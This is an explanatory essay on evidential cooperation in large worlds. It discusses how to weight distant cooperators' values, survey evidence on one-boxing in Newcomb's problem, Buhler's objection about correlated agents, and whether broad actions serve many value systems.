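A person can't infer her partners' values just from knowing what agents in general value, because her partners aren't a random sample of agents. Suppose one million agents hold value A and another million hold value B, but 10 per cent of those with A accept ECL and only 1 per cent of those with B do. There are then 100,000 cooperators with A and 10,000 with B. If every cooperator counts equally, A gets 10/11 of the weight in the compromise utility function and B gets 1/11, although the two values are equally common among all agents.

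An individual cooperator may need yet another set of weights. Suppose her choice raises the probability of cooperation by 0.001 for each of the others with values A and by 0.01 for each of those with values B. She can then expect about 100 extra cooperators of each kind, so she has reason to give A and B roughly equal weight.

### Who accepts this kind of reasoning

Hardly anyone on Earth practises ECL, so Oesterheld looks at people who accept the reasoning behind it. The usual test of whether someone accepts it is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers a player an open box containing $1,000 and a closed one. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. EDT recommends taking only the closed box, which is called "one-boxing". CDT recommends taking both, since the choice can't change what is inside them.

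In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers, one-boxing correlated at 0.139 with rejecting physicalism about the mind and at 0.15 with describing their work as Wittgensteinian. Two-boxing correlated at 0.125 with atheism. Oesterheld calls these results inconclusive, and they have little to do with what people want. Answers to the trolley problem, which asks about killing one person to save several, had a negligible correlation with one-boxing or two-boxing.

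A correlation of 0.15 is small. If philosophers split evenly on Newcomb's problem and on a second yes-or-no question, this correlation would mean that 57.5 per cent of those on one side of the second question one-boxed, against 42.5 per cent on the other, a ratio of about 1.35. But small differences can compound, because accepting ECL takes more than one-boxing. A person must also believe that the universe is very large, care about what happens far away, and be willing to act on a strange argument. If people with value A were 1.35 times as likely as people with value B to meet each of these four conditions, they would be about 3.3 times as likely to meet all four.

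One-boxing on Newcomb's problem is the norm on LessWrong, an online forum where timeless and updateless decision theory took shape. In the forum's 2012 survey, 726 people chose one box and 78 chose both, according to Carl Shulman's *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* Oesterheld says that members of LessWrong and neighbouring communities are overwhelmingly liberal and care more about animals than most people in Western countries do. Oesterheld regards their views as weak evidence about what cooperators elsewhere want.

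The philosophers' answers weaken this evidence further. Atheism is popular on LessWrong, but Shulman notes that among philosophers, most theists with an opinion one-box, while atheists lean toward two-boxing. Concern for animals shows a similar mismatch in the 2020 edition of the philosophers' survey, which had 1,785 respondents according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. A commenter on *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online post about the findings, counted 17 groups in which one-boxing was at least as common as two-boxing. One group was philosophers who approve of eating both meat and other animal products, and they split 168 to 168.

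In the same count, communitarians, who stress the moral importance of community, favoured one-boxing by 84 to 67, and virtue ethicists, who base ethics on good character, favoured it by 112 to 100. Communitarians also leaned towards one-boxing in 2009, so that link may be real. But another participant in the discussion suspects these groups just have weaker ties to analytic philosophy. The newer survey thus adds a little evidence about which views go with one-boxing, and hardly any about the values of distant cooperators. If concern for animals goes with one-boxing on a web forum but not among philosophers, the forum's history is a more likely explanation than anything in the reasoning itself.

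Oesterheld also suggests selection effects that might operate on other planets. People whose values differ from their society's mainstream have more use for cooperation. The idea of ECL is also more accessible to people who enjoy philosophy and to those who think of goals as utility functions, such as game theorists and AI researchers. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* similarly suggests that people whose aims partly oppose those of others may think about cooperation often and so discover ECL early.

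Early adopters of superrationality can be a poor guide to later ones, though. Oesterheld compares them to computer users in 1970, who needed technical skills that most people lacked. As computers became easier to use, ordinary people soon outnumbered those early users. Superrationalists could likewise come to resemble the general population, here or in older civilisations.

CLR proposes a rough correction that first weights each value system on Earth by the number and influence of its proponents who take ECL seriously. It then flattens the weights towards what we would expect without accidents of history, perhaps using surveys that include people who reject superrationality. For example, moving halfway from 10/11 and 1/11 to an even split gives weights of about 70 and 30 per cent. But flattening helps only if the imbalance is an accident. If something about value A draws its holders to cooperation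 on every planet, the original weights were right.

### From accepting ECL to deciding alike

Better surveys of who accepts ECL wouldn't resolve Jim Buhler's objection in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*. Buhler grants that we have some clues about what superrationalists in general value, but disputes that we can infer from them the values of those whose decisions correlate with a particular person's. Buhler wrote the piece in June 2023 and posted it later, with a warning that it might not reflect Buhler's current views.

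Buhler thinks people underestimate how closely two agents' beliefs and evidence must match for their decisions to correlate. A person might respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or on who presents it. If other agents do match her closely enough, Buhler expects the cause to be a shared origin, such as similar genes, experiences or mental architecture, so most of them would probably share her values. She could hardly predict the values of any who didn't.

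Tobias Baumann made a similar argument in a comment on CLR's summary of the 2017 paper. Baumann argued that if two agents reason in nearly the same way, they probably have similar genes, experiences and ideas, and these will have given them similar values. This could be true even if there were no link across the whole population between values and styles of reasoning, such as the link between value A and accepting ECL in the example above.

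Buhler rejects the claim that the values of a person's correlated agents roughly match those of all superrationalists. If correlations mostly come from shared origins, this is false, because the person's own values will be overrepresented. Buhler also doubts the weaker claim that correlated agents who don't share the person's values are typical of superrationalists. An agent with other values must still have a history that led it to reason like that person, and it would be very surprising if such histories were equally likely for every value system. Anyone who relies on the weaker claim also has to estimate how many of their correlated agents share their values, and Buhler knows of no reliable way to do so.

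Alice could instead try to work out which histories lead to reasoning like hers, and what values come with those histories. Buhler considers this hopeless in practice. Small accidents could change the result, so she would need extremely accurate, resource-intensive simulations, and she would learn little from them about anyone else's correlated agents.

Buhler supports the claim about shared origins by asking who is more likely to decide as Alice does after lunch: Alice before lunch, or a random superrationalist who shares no origin with her. The answer is obviously Alice before lunch, but most of the agents correlated with her could still be strangers, because there may be far more of them. Suppose she has 1,000 near-copies, each with a 50 per cent chance of being correlated with her, and there are 10 billion strangers, each with a one-in-a-million chance. She would then have about 500 correlated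 near-copies and 10,000 correlated strangers.

Buhler also draws an analogy with animals. When two animals look and behave exactly alike, common ancestry is a much more likely explanation than convergent evolution. But animals on Earth have common ancestors, while inhabitants of distant galaxies presumably share none with Alice. If they reason like her, the cause must be similar conditions, a pressure towards good reasoning, or coincidence. The analogy works better for other branches of a quantum universe, whose inhabitants may share most of her past.

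### If correlation comes in degrees

For simplicity, Buhler treats two agents' decisions as either correlated or not, with no degrees in between, which may make sensitivity to mood look more damaging than it is. Suppose that each agent has a one in ten chance of following the general argument about whether to cooperate, wherever it leads, and otherwise decides by some private accident that is effectively a coin toss. Suppose also that Alice initially thinks the argument is equally likely to favour cooperating or defecting.

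If Alice finds herself cooperating and not defecting, the probability that the argument favours cooperation is 0.1 higher. If the argument does favour cooperation, another agent's probability of cooperating is also 0.1 higher than if it doesn't. Her choice therefore changes that probability by

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

Oesterheld got ten million extra cooperators from this single percentage point. So a decision can depend mostly on accidents and still correlate weakly with very many other decisions.

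In this model, Alice's choice is equally good evidence about everyone who considers the argument, whatever they value, so the stronger claim about representativeness would be roughly true. But near-copies may share some of her accidents, including her mood, so her correlation with them could be far higher than 0.01. The more these shared accidents contribute, the more her own values dominate among the agents correlated with her.

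A small group of partners can also hold fairly typical values. If only one superrationalist in a million decides as Alice does, but the traits that make them decide alike have little to do with values, those partners will want much the same things as other superrationalists. An exact match would be surprising, as Buhler points out, but an approximate one might be good enough.

How accurately Alice must estimate the weights depends on how much worse she does when she gets them wrong. Suppose she divides her resources between A and B, and the benefit to each grows with the square root of what it receives. If the right weights are 10/11 and 1/11 and she splits her resources evenly, she achieves about 23 per cent less, measured by the right weights, than the best split would. If she swaps the weights and divides her resources accordingly, she achieves about 80 per cent less. When she is unsure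 of the weights, spreading her resources protects her from the worst mistakes.

### Whether one's own values have a special claim

Some people have told Oesterheld that, given so much uncertainty, we should just pursue our own values. Oesterheld replies that we don't know how common our own values are either. A person from a planet where everyone agreed might reasonably give little weight to any other particular value. But on Earth people want many different things, and whatever a person's values are, some others are probably about as common. She has no reason to assume that her values are more common than those others in the universe at large.

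This is a good answer to a worry about superrationalists in general, but not to Buhler. Alice's values may be unusually common among the agents correlated with her, because near-copies share them. Suppose that half of these agents want what she wants, and the other half are split equally among 1,000 other value systems. Her values then get a weight of 50 per cent, and each of the others gets 0.05 per cent. She should serve one of the others on its own only if she can do more than 1,000 times as much good by its standards as by hers.

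Buhler recommends that people assume ECL gives them no reason to change what they do unless they have strong evidence that it does. Given these numbers, this is sensible advice about helping any single value system other than one's own.

### Actions that serve many values

Alice's choice looks different if one action can serve hundreds of the other value systems at once. Oesterheld recommends such actions for cooperating under uncertainty. Some require no knowledge of what distant agents want, as long as someone can find out later. Examples are research into their values, spreading the idea of ECL, and ensuring that future AI systems cooperate in this way.

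Other actions require only a little knowledge of what distant agents value. Distant agents surely care less than humans about the Bible or the United States, and many probably care about satisfying the preferences of at least some others. A person who knows her values are extreme can also move towards the middle. Utilitarians, for instance, care only about welfare, but most superrationalists presumably care about other things too.

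Oesterheld argues that cooperators may gain by moving resources from private concerns to shared ones. Suppose 100 agents each care equally about welfare and something that matters to nobody else. Spending resources on welfare serves all 100 agents, while spending them on a private concern serves one. But agents who care only about their private concerns lose from the shift, and as many agents may oppose a widespread value as hold it.

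Values that seem universal can be vague. Oesterheld cites research by Paul Bain and colleagues, who asked people to imagine how various changes would affect society in 2050. Participants supported a change most reliably when they expected it to make people more caring and moral. But a devout Jain and a devout Salafist may disagree about how a caring and moral person behaves.

To see whether broad actions are still worthwhile if Buhler is right, suppose again that half of Alice's correlated agents share her values. She can produce 1 unit by her own values, or carry out a project that does nothing for them but produces 3 units by the values of 60 per cent of the others. The project also costs 20 per cent of the others 3 units each. By the compromise, it is worth

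0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) × 3 = 0.6,

compared with 0.5 for pursuing her own values. She should choose the project, and she doesn't need to know which value systems are in the 60 per cent.

If 80 per cent of Alice's correlated agents shared her values, the project would be the worse choice even if it helped all the others, since it would be worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 against 0.8. Broad actions are therefore a good response if her correlated agents' values are hard to predict, but not if nearly all of them share hers. A project that also serves her own values is safer. If the original project gave her values 0.8 units, it would be worth 0.64 + 0.24 = 0.88 in the 80 per cent case, which is still more than 0.8.

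Alice still needs some idea of how many value systems the project helps and harms. Buhler doubts that there are easy wins, and thinks that someone acting on poor predictions is more likely to sacrifice her own goals for nothing than to gain from trade. This is a serious objection to any particular estimate, but it is weaker against research, because research doesn't commit Alice to a view about what others want.

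Alice may also have to allow for a wider range of values than a study of evolved species would suggest. Evolution gives some reason to expect widespread concern about happiness and suffering, but misaligned AI systems could want almost anything. The more such systems there are among the cooperators, the harder it is to find a project that most of her partners would welcome.

Broad projects can also neglect the same values every time. CLR imagines a group with popular aims whose members think only crudely about the compromise, because crude thinking leads to popular projects, and who assume that everyone else will do the same. But people with rare or complicated values don't have that reason to be crude, and if everyone supported only popular projects, they would get nothing from the compromise and have no reason to join it. Still, CLR wonders whether humans can get such details right at all,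 and considers it less risky to work on priorities one shares with others than to look for opportunities to help unfamiliar values.

### When influence runs one way

Correlation between decisions need not be mutual, because it depends on what each agent already knows. A superintelligence that has worked out exactly what Alice will do learns nothing about her from its own choice. But Alice knows nothing about what the superintelligence will do, so her choice may still give her evidence about its choice.

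Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's, but none of this holds in reverse. Although Bob's choice is the one Alice can influence, she will gain nothing by helping him if he reasons as she does, because he will help Charlie rather than her.

Alice wants Bob to help her, and from his point of view, she is the agent whose choice is evidence about his own. She should therefore follow the rule "help the agent whose choice is evidence about yours", under which she helps Charlie and Bob helps her. Finnveden makes a related argument.

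If this is right, Alice needs to know the values of the agents who influence her in order to decide whom to help. Even a complete list of the values of the agents she influences wouldn't be enough. The well-informed superintelligence doesn't influence her, so the rule gives her no reason to serve its goals, even though she hopes it will serve hers.
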